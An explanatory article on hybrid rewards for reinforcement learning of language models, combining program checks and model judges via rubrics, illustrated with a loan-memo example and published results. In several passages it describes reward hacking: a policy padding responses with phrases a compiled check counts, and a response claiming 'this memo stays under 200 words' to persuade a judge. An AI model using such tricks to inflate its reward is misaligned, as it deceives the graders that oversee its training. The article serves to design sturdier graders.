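# Hybrid rewards: scoring one response with program checks and model judges

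## Why one response gets two kinds of grader

A hybrid reward is a single training score for a language model's response that combines the results of ordinary program code with the judgments of a second language model. Developers use these scores in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model writes responses, receives a score for each one and learns to write more like those that scored well. Two graders are useful because a single request often includes different kinds of requirements. Code can exactly check those that come down to a figure or a count, while a language model is needed to judge others, such as whether an explanation is clear.

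A prompt might ask for a memo recommending one of three loans. The memo must state the total interest on a loan of 10,000 euros at 6% simple interest over three years, which is 10,000 × 0.06 × 3 = 1,800 euros. It must also contain a comparison table and have at most 200 words. Its reasoning must be clear to a lay reader, and its tone must be candid without being alarming. A program can check the interest figure, the table and the word limit. Clarity and tone need judgement, and because training can produce many thousands of memos, that judgement usually has to come from a model rather than a person.

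### Where the score comes from

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, samples a response to a prompt. A grader gives the response a numerical score, the reward, and the training algorithm then makes the response's tokens (the word fragments the model writes) more or less probable in future. Nobody has to write an example answer for the policy to copy, but training depends heavily on the grader, because the policy learns whatever raises the reward. Researchers call it reward hacking when the reward rises but the responses don't get better.

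*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank responses to the same prompt, a separate network (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and training uses its predictions as the reward. This works for almost any kind of text, but the criteria stay hidden inside the network. A single preference score for the loan memo would not show whether the problem was a wrong interest figure or a clumsy sentence. *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* (Wolfe) adds that reward models can overfit to surface features such as length and formatting.

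Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a function that tests the response, for example by comparing its final number with a known answer. In the version that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced, the function gives a reward of 10 for a correct response and 0 otherwise. Such a function is a program check, which is code that decides deterministically whether a response meets a criterion. Program checks are hard to exploit, but they can test only requirements that a program can compute.

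A model judge is a language model that developers prompt or train to decide whether, or how well, a response meets a stated criterion. It can grade almost anything that a person can describe in a sentence, which is more than a program can check. But model judges have known biases. Wolfe notes that they tend to favour longer responses and text that they generated themselves, and that when they compare two responses, the order in which the responses appear can affect their verdict.

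A rubric tells the graders what to look for. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, attach to each prompt its own list of k criteria. Each criterion has a weight w, and each receives a verdict c of 1 if the response meets it and 0 if it does not. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Dividing by the total weight keeps rewards comparable between prompts whose rubrics differ in length. The formula reduces to RLVR when the only criterion compares the response to a known answer. Gunjal and colleagues used a judge for every verdict, but the formula also works with verdicts from code. A hybrid reward uses code for some of the c values and a judge for the others.

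### How a score becomes a training signal

A reward of 0.8 is hard to interpret on its own. It could belong to the best memo the policy can currently write or to the worst of the batch. Earlier methods such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) dealt with this by training a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper alternative, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy writes several responses to the same prompt, 64 of them in the original work, and the average reward of this group becomes the yardstick. The advantage of response i is

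Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where rᵢ is the reward of that response, mean(r) is the average reward in the group and std(r) is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the group's rewards spread. A positive advantage makes the tokens of the response more probable and a negative one makes them less probable. Every token in a response receives the same advantage. If a memo gets the interest right and then frightens the reader, one number has to stand for both.

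Suppose the policy writes four memos for the loan prompt, all five criteria carry equal weight, and every verdict is correct.

| | Memo A | Memo B | Memo C | Memo D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States interest of 1,800 euros | yes | yes | yes | no (1,910) |
| At most 200 words | yes (185) | no (240) | yes (190) | no (260) |
| Contains a comparison table | yes | yes | yes | no |
| A lay reader can follow it | yes | yes | no | yes |
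| Candid without alarming | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Reward | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Advantage | +1.34 | +0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |

The rewards average 0.7 and their standard deviation is about 0.224, so memo A's normalized reward is (1.0 − 0.7) / 0.224, or roughly 1.34. Memo D's figure of 1,910 euros comes from compounding the interest each year.

Only reward differences within the group affect the advantages. If all four memos had contained a table, that criterion would have added the same amount to every reward, and the advantages would have depended only on the other four criteria. If every response in a group earns the same reward, the policy learns nothing from that group. Dividing by the standard deviation is common but optional. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026), for example, omits it during training.

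### When one grader does everything

If a model judge grades all five criteria and mistakenly treats memo B, at 240 words, as within the limit, B's reward rises to 1.0 and its advantage rises from +0.45 to +0.96. Memo A's advantage falls from +1.34 to +0.96, although the judge graded A correctly, and memo C's falls from −0.45 to −0.58. Training then reinforces the over-long memo as strongly as the compliant one.

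Such mistakes do occur. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *VERIF*, found a model judge particularly weak on length and keyword requirements. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, describe a prompt that asks which college to choose and requires the letter p at least 15 times in the answer. One response contains 16 and the other 13. A judge that only read the responses preferred the one with 13 in all three repeats, whichever response came first, and in one ordering it said that only this response met the requirement. A second judge, which could run Python, used it to count the letters and chose the right response in six runs out of six. One prompt cannot show how often judges that only read will fail, but it does show that a judge can be given the correct criterion and still return the wrong verdict.

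In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 205 models how many identical items a sequence contained. Models typically counted exactly up to some length and then failed abruptly. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627. Letting models reason before they answered did not change the median. These limits do not carry over directly to a 200-word memo, because words differ from one another and a judge with room to reason can number them as it goes, which is impossible with a row of identical symbols. Still, a line of code counts 200 words or 20,000 exactly and with very little compute, so it is hard to see what a developer gains by asking a judge instead.

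In *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that judges which reason only in text have limited ability to compute accurately or verify complex constraints, and they train judges to use a code executor. A judge that only reads can also be persuaded by claims in the text. If a memo ends with "this memo stays under 200 words", the judge might believe it. As Liu and Wang observe, a claim of compliance cannot change the count that a program returns.

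Grading with programs alone causes a different problem, since it means dropping clarity and tone from the loan rubric. Memos A and C both pass the three remaining checks and receive an advantage of +0.82, even though memo C is opaque and alarming and had a negative advantage under the full rubric. Memo B is clear and well judged but 40 words too long, and its advantage falls to zero. The policy would learn to write short memos with a table and the right figure, but not to make them understandable to borrowers.

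A program that checks tone by banning words such as "ruin" and "danger" would miss a memo that frightens a borrower without using them, and could reject a candid memo that needs one of them. Older text metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE also rely on wording, scoring a text by how many word sequences it shares with a reference answer. Wolfe notes that metrics of this type tend to correlate poorly with human preferences, since an open-ended question has many good answers that share little wording.

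Splitting the rubric keeps the judge from making mistakes about the word limit, the table and the interest, provided the code that checks them is sound. The judge is as likely as before to make mistakes about clarity and tone.

### From checked constraints to graded criteria

Program checks entered general-purpose training before rubrics did. *Tulu 3* applied them to mathematics and to instruction following, where its developers combined ordinary prompts with constraints from a fixed list and wrote a verification function for each type of constraint. Such checks could have enforced the loan memo's word limit but would not have assessed its tone. The developers also tried adding a reward model's scores to the program's results and advised against it, though they ran that trial on school mathematics problems, where the main requirement is a correct answer.

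In 2025 several groups began to combine graders or to break the judge's task into smaller parts. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduced RewardAgent, in which a language model reads the instruction and decides which verification agents to call. One agent checks factual accuracy, and another writes and runs Python code to check constraints such as length. The system then adds their scores to the output of a preference-based reward model. Peng, Qi and colleagues used it to rank finished responses and to select training pairs. Later that year, Peng and colleagues also divided the checks between code and a model in VerIF, which computes rewards during reinforcement learning. Code checks length, format and keywords, a reasoning model judges the remaining constraints together in one pass, and the reward is the average of the two results. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal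 and colleagues had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific prompt, which made the judge's task far more specific but didn't add any program checks.

The systems of 2026 combine the two lines of work, and most choose the grader separately for each criterion. For questions about images, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026, *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*) tag each criterion when they create the rubric. If the tag names a verifier, a language model only extracts the value stated in the response, and code compares that value with the target. A judge scores the criteria that have no verifier. Weng and colleagues use the prompt to build a rubric for the judge and a separate set of code checkers for explicit constraints before training starts, and they add an overall quality score from a model. Liu and Wang give the judge a Python interpreter and let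 it decide for each criterion whether to run a program.

All three designs would probably use code to check the 200-word limit, but that decision comes at a different point in each. Yu and colleagues make it while writing the rubric. Weng and colleagues make it in a parallel step that uses the prompt but not the rubric. Liu and Wang leave it until grading, when the judge already has the memo.

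## Sorting criteria between the program and the judge

A program can score a criterion if code can check it using the response and, where necessary, a target stored in the rubric. Code can check the loan memo's word limit from the response alone, but to check the interest figure it also needs a target, 1,800 euros, which somebody has to work out in advance. The judge scores whether a lay reader can follow the memo, because code can't determine that by comparing the response with a stored value.

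Liu and Wang use nearly the same test. They call a criterion mechanical if a program can decide it from the response string alone, and their examples include word and paragraph counts, capitalization, forbidden terms, valid formats and arithmetic. Yu and colleagues focus more on the kind of answer expected. An option letter or a time of day can match a known answer exactly, but a paraphrase of a reference text needs a judge.

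Broad categories are a poor guide to whether code or a model should check a borderline criterion. Peng and colleagues assign format to code in their method description, but count it with style and content in their data statistics because Python cannot easily verify some format requirements, such as a hierarchical structure. Their sorting prompt assigns the language of a response to a model, whereas Weng and colleagues list it among the properties that code may check. Sorting each criterion individually is safer. Code can easily detect whether the memo contains a table with three rows, but the judge must assess whether the table is well organised, even though both criteria concern format.

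### Strict requirements and checkable requirements

It is tempting to send strict requirements to the program and matters of degree to the judge. But how binding a criterion is and how a grader can check it are separate questions, and the vocabulary of the field makes them easy to confuse. For Peng and colleagues, a hard constraint is one that simple rules can verify. For Liu and Wang, a hard rule is an explicit requirement that no acceptable response may violate, and a judge may have to decide it by reading. They call the remaining criteria principles, meaning qualities that a response can have to a greater or lesser degree. A rubric for the loan memo could contain all four combinations:

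| | Code can settle it | A judge has to read the memo |
|---|---|---|
| Every acceptable memo must meet it | Has at most 200 words | Does not promise that the bank will approve the loan |
| A memo can meet it to some degree | Keeps its sentences short on average | Explains the recommendation clearly |

Liu and Wang score a hard rule as 0 or 1 and a principle from 0 to 100, whether the verdict is based on a program's output or on reading. In Yu and colleagues' rubric, one field marks a criterion as essential or additional, and a separate field names the program that checks it, if there is one. Their programs can also give partial credit. The text check returns a similarity between 0 and 1, and the check for objects in an image measures how much the box in the response overlaps the correct one.

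A pipeline will get some priorities wrong if it merges the question of whether a program can check a criterion with the question of whether that criterion is mandatory. If only program-checkable criteria can be mandatory, a missing table may lower a memo's score more than a false promise of approval. A rubric writer who wanted to forbid the promise would then have to use a list of banned words, which works no better here than it does for tone.

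### The Boolean loophole

A rubric writer can make almost any criterion look checkable by a program by recasting it as true or false. Yu and colleagues give the example of an image description that must correctly say a man wears a red hat and stands to the left of a bicycle. The rubric could store "True" as the target and assign the criterion to the program that compares expressions. At scoring time, a language model would read the response, judge the description correct and pass "True" to the program, which would only check that this value matched the target.

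In this case, the model makes the whole judgement and the program contributes nothing. The model also has less information than an ordinary judge. The system hides the target from the extractor, the model that finds the value a response states, so that the extractor can't copy the target. An extractor judging a description therefore has no reference description to compare it with. It can still guess the target, because a writer would normally phrase such a criterion so that "True" is the right answer. The training statistics would still list the criterion as verified by code.

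Yu and colleagues close the loophole by requiring programs to check a value taken from the response, never a judgement made by the extractor. Their instructions restrict the expression check to raw values such as option letters, formulas and numbers. They also give the models that write the rubrics only the checks that suit the task, such as the text check for reading text in an image.

In the loan memo, the figure of 1,800 euros qualifies for a program check because it appears in the text. "The advice is sound: True" doesn't qualify because the grader supplies those words. Some yes-or-no answers should still qualify, since the rule concerns where the value comes from. If the prompt asked whether the first loan was cheaper than the second and the response answered "yes", a program could compare that answer with the target.

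Whether a criterion goes to the program or the judge can also change what earns credit. Yu and colleagues describe a test question about which component of a power plant uses coal and water to make steam. One response, built to test the graders, described the process at length, mentioned a "main heat exchange vessel" and said that the exact label depends on the terminology, but never named the boiler. A judge gave it full credit because the description matched what a boiler does. The extractor found no answer to pass on, so the program returned 0.

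The rubric writer has to decide whether the question requires a name before assigning the criterion to the program or the judge. If it does, a response that only describes the answer should score zero. If a good description is enough, the criterion belongs with the judge, because correct paraphrases would fail a text comparison.

### Splitting a mixed criterion

Some criteria contain a part for each grader. Suppose the loan rubric required that the memo "correctly explains what the loan will cost". The cost is a number with one right value, and the explanation needs judgement. A developer can divide the criterion in two:

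- The memo states the total interest on the loan. An extractor finds the figure, and a program compares it with the stored target of 1,800 euros.
- The memo explains in plain words how it arrives at the cost. A judge decides.

The first criterion leaves out the figure because Yu and colleagues keep the target out of the criterion's text and hide it from the extractor. The two parts should also share the original criterion's weight. If each kept the full weight, the split would unintentionally double the importance of cost in the reward.

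Memo D, which gives a compounded figure of 1,910 euros, shows why the wording of the second part matters. Under the mixed criterion, one judge might reward its clear explanation and another might deny it credit for the wrong figure, and the developer could not tell why from the score. After the split, D fails on the figure but can still earn credit for setting out its calculation clearly. If the second part required an explanation of simple interest, D would fail both parts because of a single misunderstanding. Either version is defensible, but the developer should know which one the rubric contains.

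Some combined criteria should not be split. To decide whether the memo's reasons support the loan it recommends, a judge has to see both the reasons and the recommendation. A program could still compare the name of the recommended loan with a target, but that would be an additional criterion, not a replacement. Yu and colleagues ask for items that each cover one key point, but they also warn rubric writers against dividing points too finely and counting them twice.

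### When the system chooses the grader

Criteria can be assigned to the program or the judge as early as when the rubric is written. Yu and colleagues have several models draft a rubric for each question, and a further step merges the drafts and keeps the items that most of them contain. Each finished criterion has a tag that names one of six kinds of check (text, expression, time, list, bounding box or point) or none. *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) follows a similar plan for about 110,000 questions in science, medicine, writing, chat and instruction following. Its rubrics divide criteria into verifiable ones, which go to a rule-based grader, and semantic ones, which go to a language model. Each grader returns 0 or 1.

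Routing at this stage has practical advantages. The model that writes a criterion sees the question, and often a reference answer, so it can record the target at the same time. Developers can inspect the routes before training begins, and every response to a prompt goes through the same graders. But a bad route stays in place throughout training unless somebody notices it. The scoring model also has to follow the tags, and in tests by Yu and colleagues, an untrained one did so for only 82% of criteria.

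Weng and colleagues use a separate pass over the prompt, which has two steps. In the first, a model extracts explicit constraints, but only of types on a closed list. The list covers counts of words, characters, sentences and paragraphs, required and forbidden keywords, the language of the response, opening and closing text, list and output formats, and punctuation. This step excludes semantic, factual and stylistic requirements. In the second step, a model turns the extracted constraints into Python.

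The closed list is partly a safety measure. A user's prompt can contain any text, including instructions meant to make a model write harmful code. The code-writing model receives only structured constraints of known types, so it needs little more than string matching, search patterns and counting. The separate pass also means that a program still checks a word limit if the rubric writer overlooks it. But the design doesn't prevent the rubric from including the same limit, in which case both graders score it.

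The list also excludes some criteria that pass the working test. Weng and colleagues work from prompts alone, without reference answers, so their system would have no stored target for the loan's interest. The judge would have to check the figure of 1,800 euros, although a program could do so if given the value.

Liu and Wang let the judge decide at scoring time which criteria to check with a program, so their rubric does not assign criteria to a grader. The judge writes a single program for all the criteria that need computation and bases those verdicts on its output. It can run up to three programs per response, which lets it fix one that fails.

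Letting the judge write the code is the most flexible arrangement, because nobody has to foresee every kind of check. The letter-p requirement in the college prompt would not fit neatly into a list of word counts and keywords, but the judge can write a line of code for it. The judge can also adapt the program to an unusual layout.

But this flexibility causes problems in reinforcement learning, where the responses to one prompt are compared with each other. If the judge counts the words in memo A but only estimates those in memo B, their scores will differ partly because of the method. Programs written separately for each response can also fail. In the examples that Liu and Wang used to train their judge, where the teacher model had only one attempt, a program failed in 17.2% of the judging episodes.

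None of these works tests when to route criteria while holding the rubrics and graders constant, so the choice between routing in advance and leaving it to the judge rests mainly on such practical arguments. On those grounds, fixing the route in advance makes more sense for training wherever the developer can foresee the check. Leaving the decision to the judge makes more sense for unusual requirements, or when the system has to score prompts that nobody has prepared.

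### How much a program can settle

Peng and colleagues tested the value of splitting in a pilot experiment before they trained any policy. Each test item contained an instruction and two responses, and the grader had to pick the response that followed the instruction better. In some pairs the worse response broke only hard constraints (length, format or keyword requirements), and in others it broke only soft ones (style or content). The table gives the percentage of pairs each method judged correctly. QwQ-32B reasons at length before it answers, while Qwen2.5-72B is larger but does not.

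| Method | Hard constraints broken | Soft constraints broken | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 60.6 | 13.2 | 48.6 |
| Judge only (QwQ-32B) | 31.5 | 48.1 | 37.4 |
| Judge only (Qwen2.5-72B) | 19.7 | 45.3 | 28.6 |
| Code for hard, QwQ-32B for soft | 61.3 | 48.1 | 58.1 |

Guessing would be right half the time, so scores as low as 13.2% probably mean that ties counted as errors. Ties are expected when two responses differ only in style, because code that detects no difference between them gives both the same score.

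The combined method does about as well as the better grader in each column, so splitting the criteria kept the strengths of both graders but did not make either better at its own task. Code alone beats the judge alone overall, but that ranking depends on the mix of pairs. At these success rates, the QwQ judge would do better than code if fewer than about 55% of the pairs broke hard constraints and the rest broke soft ones.

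Both judges are old by late-2026 standards, and a current model would probably narrow the gap on hard constraints. The reasoning judge already scored 31.5% on these, against 19.7% for the other judge. The size of the gap is therefore a poor predictor of how much a new pipeline would gain.

The share of a rubric that code can check varies widely. In the data that Yu and colleagues used to train their grading model, 61.1% of 58,224 criteria have a program check, and 85.3% of the questions have at least one such criterion. Most of these are visual questions with known answers, so there is usually a target to check against. In the training data of Peng and colleagues, only 22.3% of the constraints concern length and keywords, while the other 77.7% concern format, content and style. The loan memo, with three checkable criteria out of five, resembles the first dataset.

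The share also depends on what the developer allows code to check. Weng and colleagues ran their extraction step on about 5,000 prompts from Peng and colleagues' dataset and found 8,887 checkable constraints, or 1.78 per prompt. The full dataset averages 6.2 constraints per prompt, so a 22.3% share would be about 1.4. If the sample is typical and both groups count constraints the same way, the longer list of what code may check raises the share to roughly 29%. Paragraph counts and required opening words make up 40% of the constraints Weng and colleagues extracted, and Peng and colleagues appear to count most such requirements under format or content.

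Liu and Wang give two related figures, but neither measures the share of criteria that code settled. Hard rules make up 56% of their criteria, but "hard" describes how binding a criterion is, not whether code checks it. Their judge called a program in 58.9% of the judging episodes used for training, but one program might cover a single criterion or all of them.

### Compiling the whole rubric into code

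*Compiling the Subjective* (Chauhan, 2026) describes judge-code-guided reinforcement learning (JC-RL), which scores every criterion with a program instead of a model judge. A coding model translates the rubric for each prompt into a Python function that computes the reward. Chauhan reports that a version that prepares the functions before training scored 70.05 on creative-writing benchmarks. Training with a language model as the grader scored 72.72 but took more than twice as long.

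That is a small loss for such a gain in speed, and creative writing is not an obvious place to expect this result. But an average score does not show which criteria were successfully translated into code. Chauhan points out that the work on JC-RL did not test whether qualities such as empathy or emotional resonance can be compiled into a program. To score empathy, the coding model has to guess which words or structures will accompany it. The model makes this judgement before the response exists, and the program applies the same guess to every response.

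Chauhan calls the execution of such code "non-hackable", which is a fair description of the arithmetic, but the reward may still be exploitable. If the function counts sympathetic phrases, the policy can add more of them without making its responses more considerate. JC-RL includes extra scripts that penalise verbosity and hallucination, which suggests that its developers expected some exploitation of this kind.

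Sampling criteria may also be a less drastic way to save time. Chauhan reports that JC-RL's developers proved that scoring one randomly chosen criterion out of nine still gives an unbiased estimate of the training gradient, and that a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way performed as well as one trained on all nine. If the result carries over to criteria that a judge scores, a pipeline could cut most of the judge's work without having to rewrite criteria such as empathy as Python checks.

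Compiling a rubric into functions makes most sense when most of its criteria are structural, or when the judge is so slow that training would otherwise be impractical. Even then, a developer can first run the functions and the judge on the same few hundred responses, and keep the judge for any criterion on which the two often disagree.

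## Writing the program checks and feeding them the right value

A program check can return the wrong verdict. It can deny credit for a criterion the response meets (a false negative) or give credit for one it doesn't meet (a false positive). Either error can come from the comparison or from the value passed to it. For example, a program that compares numbers correctly will reject a correct loan memo if it receives the total repayment of 11,800 euros instead of the interest of 1,800 euros.

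### How each check decides

The table lists the common kinds of check, with a typical way each one wrongly passes a response and a typical way it wrongly fails one. Most of these errors happen because the code compares something slightly different from what the criterion means.

| Check | Gives credit when | Typical false negative | Typical false positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact text | the two strings are identical | "export volume" for "Export Volume" | "Paris", meaning the town in Texas |
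| Normalized text | the strings match after the code strips case, spaces and punctuation | "volume of exports" for "Export Volume" | "18.00" for "1,800" |
| Number with a tolerance | the difference is small enough | "1.8 thousand", read as 1.8 | a miscalculated 1,790 for 1,800, with a tolerance of 1% |
| Symbolic equivalence | both expressions have the same value | 45° for π/4 | 4/6, when the task was to simplify it to 2/3 |
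| List | the items match | "M31" for "M-31" | the right items in the wrong order, when the prompt asked for a ranking |
| Date or time | both parse to the same moment | "3/4/2026" for 3 April, read as 4 March | 18:15 in the wrong time zone |
| Coordinates | boxes overlap or points lie close together | a box around only the visible part of a half-hidden object | a point just outside a very small object |
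| Unit tests | the submitted code returns the expected outputs | a result that differs only by a rounding error | a function that returns 1,800 for every loan |
| Count or pattern | the count or search result satisfies the rule | a memo that exceeds the limit only because table borders count as words | "interesting" for the required word "interest" |

A looser check usually rejects fewer correct answers but accepts more wrong ones. The text check that Yu and colleagues use can be set to ignore case, spaces and punctuation, and it can compare a response with several acceptable answers and keep the best score. Ignoring punctuation is sensible for a chart label, but it makes €18.00 and €1,800 match.

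A numerical tolerance should be small enough to reject the mistakes the criterion is meant to catch. Memo D uses compound interest and gets 1,910 euros, which is 6.1% too high. A 10% tolerance would accept that answer, even though compounding is probably the most common mistake on a simple-interest question. Since the question has an exact answer, a tolerance of a few cents is enough.

Symbolic checks parse two expressions and test whether they are mathematically equal, so a stored target of 4/6 matches a response of 2/3. Yu and colleagues put units and context in the wording of the criterion, not in the stored expression. For times, the extractor reports the format along with the value, so a program can recognize "6:15 PM" and "18:15" as the same time.

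When a response marks several objects in an image, the program also has to match each box to an object. Yu and colleagues' program finds the pairing with the greatest total overlap and divides that total by the number of boxes in the response or the reference, whichever is larger, so missing and extra boxes both lower the score.

Unit tests apply when the response is a program. If the prompt had asked for a function that calculates simple interest, a test could call it with 10,000 euros, 6% and three years and check that it returns 1,800. One test is too few, because a function that always returns 1,800 would pass. The tests should run in a sandbox because the policy's code may loop forever or delete files. A sandbox is an isolated environment with a time limit and no access to the network or the training system.

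### How often answer checkers are wrong

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (*From Accuracy to Robustness*, 2025) measured the errors of three widely used checkers for mathematical answers. They took 1,000 problems from each of four training datasets, had several models answer them, and asked GPT-4o whether each answer matched the stored one. GPT-4o's labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample of 1,000. The table gives recall, the percentage of correct answers that a checker accepted, for responses from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. The last column comes from another dataset that includes physics and finance.

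| Checker | MATH | Skywork-OR1 (harder mathematics) | WebInstruct-Verified (general science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verl (mostly string matching) | 92 | 78 | 35 |
| Qwen-Math (parses formulas) | 95 | 86 | 58 |
| Hugging Face Math-Verify (parses formulas) | 95 | 88 | 47 |

The checkers' precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, was at least 98% throughout, but outside mathematics even the best checker rejected 42% of the correct answers. Correctness was judged against the stored answer, so the study could not reveal cases where the stored answer itself was wrong.

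The rejected answers were often correct in a different notation. One stored answer was C(n, 4), the number of ways to choose four items from n, and the response gave it as n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24. Another response gave an angle as 45° where the target was π/4. *TinyV* (2025) identifies natural language in the response or the target as the main cause of false negatives. For example, a parser built for formulas will probably not match "3 hours" with "180 minutes".

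Huang and colleagues also found that recall was lower for stronger models, which solve harder problems whose answers tend to have more possible forms. A checker that works well at the start of training may therefore reject more correct answers as the policy improves.

How much this harms training depends on whether the errors are random. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model on school mathematics and reversed the checker's verdict at random with probability ε. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward becomes

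E[r] = (1 − 2ε)c + ε

When a checker reverses 10% of its verdicts (ε = 0.1), correct answers earn 0.9 on average and wrong ones 0.1, so correct answers still earn more. GRPO subtracts the group average, which removes the constant ε, and divides by the standard deviation, which makes up for much of the smaller gap between correct and wrong answers. Two training runs with 10% of verdicts reversed achieved 91% and 106% of the improvement that an exact checker produced. When Hou instead rewarded any answer in the required format, right or wrong, the two runs achieved 30% and 16%.

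The false negatives that Huang and colleagues found are systematic, since a checker that cannot convert degrees will reject 45° every time. Suppose that interest is the only criterion and all four loan memos state it correctly, but one writes "EUR 1.800" and the checker misreads it. If the checker had read it correctly, the rewards would be equal and the policy would learn nothing from the group. Instead, the three accepted memos each receive an advantage of +0.58 and the rejected one receives −1.73, so the policy learns to avoid that notation.

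To recover such answers, Huang and colleagues add a small language model as a fallback, which re-examines only the answers that the rule-based checker rejects. In training on mathematics, this raised the average score on six benchmarks from 55.0 to 57.3 and took 25.7% more time. On general science, where the checker missed more, a different fallback model raised the score on a test of graduate-level questions from 41.4 to 45.0.

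This kind of fallback can only turn rejections into acceptances, so it can correct false negatives but can't remove false positives, and it may add more. One fallback model that Huang and colleagues fine-tuned for the task ended up accepting a lone bracket as a correct answer. When the possible notations are few and known, as with sums of money, improving the parser first seems safer.

### Letting a model write the checks

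Requirements such as a word limit or a compulsory phrase differ from prompt to prompt, and a training set may contain thousands of them. Weng and colleagues have a language model write the code and then test whether it runs. For the loan memo, the process would go as follows:

1. The model extracts "at most 200 words" as a structured entry, with the type "word count" and a maximum of 200, and turns it into a Python function that returns pass or fail.
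2. The system runs the function once on a test prompt and response.
3. If the code does not compile, raises an error or exceeds the time limit, the model writes it again, up to three times.
4. The system discards a function that still fails.

The code for the word limit could be very short:

```python
def at_most_200_words(response):
    return len(response.split()) <= 200
```

This function would pass the test run, but it would probably reject memo A. The `split` command cuts the text at every space and line break, so in a table typed with vertical bars, each bar and each group of dashes counts as a word. A table with four columns, a header, a dividing line and three loans has 25 bars and four groups of dashes. Memo A has 185 words of actual text, but the function would count 214.

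The test run in Weng and colleagues' procedure shows that the code runs, but not that its verdict is right, because the test response comes without an expected verdict. A function that required fewer than 200 words instead of at most 200 would also pass. A developer could add a few responses with known verdicts, such as one of exactly 200 words, one of 201 and one that contains a table.

Writing such tests for every prompt would be impractical, but Weng and colleagues extracted constraints from about 5,000 prompts, and these fall into only eleven types. A developer could test one function per type thoroughly and let the model supply only the numbers and phrases, much as the Tulu 3 developers did. Keyword checks deserve particular care because about 40% of the extracted constraints require or forbid certain words or phrases, while only 7% limit the number of words. Whether "interesting" counts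 as "interest" will affect more prompts than how a word counter treats table borders.

A function can also fail later, on an unusual response. The system then retries it, and if it keeps failing, the system counts the constraint as unmet. This lowers the response's reward even if the response met the requirement. Even with the closed list of constraint types, Weng and colleagues advise running the generated code in a sandbox with restricted permissions and auditing it before deployment.

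### Finding the value in the response

A word count needs only the memo's text, but the interest check must also identify which number is meant to be the interest. Training on math problems usually solves this by requiring the answer in a set place. Hou's checker reads the expression in a box, or the final line if there is no box.

Reading the value from a prescribed place depends on the policy following the format. Before training, Hou's model produced a well-formed answer 17% of the time from the question alone and 94% of the time with three worked examples in the prompt. A prescribed place is also unattractive for a loan memo because it changes the product. Borrowers do not expect a boxed number at the end of a letter, and a policy that has to add one for the grader will keep adding it after training.

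Yu and colleagues instead rely on their extractor to find the value wherever the response states it. The extractor receives the text of the question, the response, the wording of the criterion and the name of the check. It writes a sentence or two on where the response states the value, followed by a call to the check that contains only this value. The program adds the stored target and compares the two. Yu and colleagues give these pairs as examples:

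| Check | Stored with the rubric | Passed on by the extractor | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Export Volume | Export Volume | identical |
| Expression | 4/6 | 2/3 | mathematically equal |
| Time | 18:15 | 18:15 | same time |
| List | M-30, M-31, M-31UK | M-30, M-31 | one item missing |
| Bounding box | 531, 118, 892, 435 | 529, 119, 890, 433 | overlap of about 0.98 |
| Point | 591, 234 | 589, 236 | two units off in each direction |

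If the response states no value, the extractor passes on an empty string or list, and the response fails the check. The extractor must also pass on badly formatted coordinates unchanged, so that the program handles them. Otherwise the model might repair them in one response and not in another.

The extractor is now the part most likely to make mistakes. Before training, the model supplied the right value for 91.5% of the checkable criteria on a held-out test set. Yu and colleagues raised this to 96.3% by training it with reinforcement learning on values extracted by several stronger models, so even a perfect comparison would receive a wrong value in about one case in 27.

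### What the extractor should not see

The extractor's input never includes the target. Memo D states 1,910 euros, but if the extractor were given the expected figure of 1,800, it might return 1,800 instead, especially if that number appeared elsewhere in the memo. The program would then be comparing the target with itself, and the check would pass.

Yu and colleagues also hide the image from the extractor, because a model that can see the source can answer the question itself. One of their test questions shows a table of books and prices and asks which book is the cheapest. The response surrounds the prices with pages of elaborate mathematics and never names a book, so the extractor returned an empty string. An extractor with access to the table could find the correct answer, the book about Asia, and might credit the response with it. In Yu and colleagues' audits, showing the extractor either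 the target or the image led to more undeserved credit.

A hidden target can still leak through the rest of the rubric. In this system, a single model call extracts the values and also judges the criteria that need judgement, using a reference text for those criteria. If the reference for "explains how it arrives at the cost" included the line 10,000 × 0.06 × 3 = 1,800, the model would see the target while extracting the value. Either the reference has to leave out the result or the two tasks need separate calls.

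In text-only tasks, the extractor may also be able to calculate the answer instead of taking it from the response. Without the image, an extractor cannot work out which book is cheapest unless the response supplies the prices, but the loan prompt contains the amount, the rate and the term, from which any competent model can calculate 1,800. A developer could withhold the prompt and ask only for "the total interest on the first loan", but the memo is likely to repeat the figures. The developer could also have the extractor quote the exact words that state the value, and use a program to confirm that the quotation appears in the memo. This would stop the extractor from inventing a figure, though not from choosing the wrong one of several.

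### Running code on the response

In Liu and Wang's system, the judge writes and runs its own program on the response, so no separate extractor prepares a value. The interpreter stops any program after three seconds, and the judge may cite only output that the interpreter returned.

The college prompt also forbids the words "DuPage" and "Dade", so the judge's program searched for both in any capitalization. It counted the letter p twice, once in lowercase only and once in both cases. The double count was sensible because the prompt specified "the letter p", while the generated rubric narrowed this to lowercase. A response with 14 lowercase p's and two capital ones would satisfy the user but fail the rubric, even if the program counted accurately.

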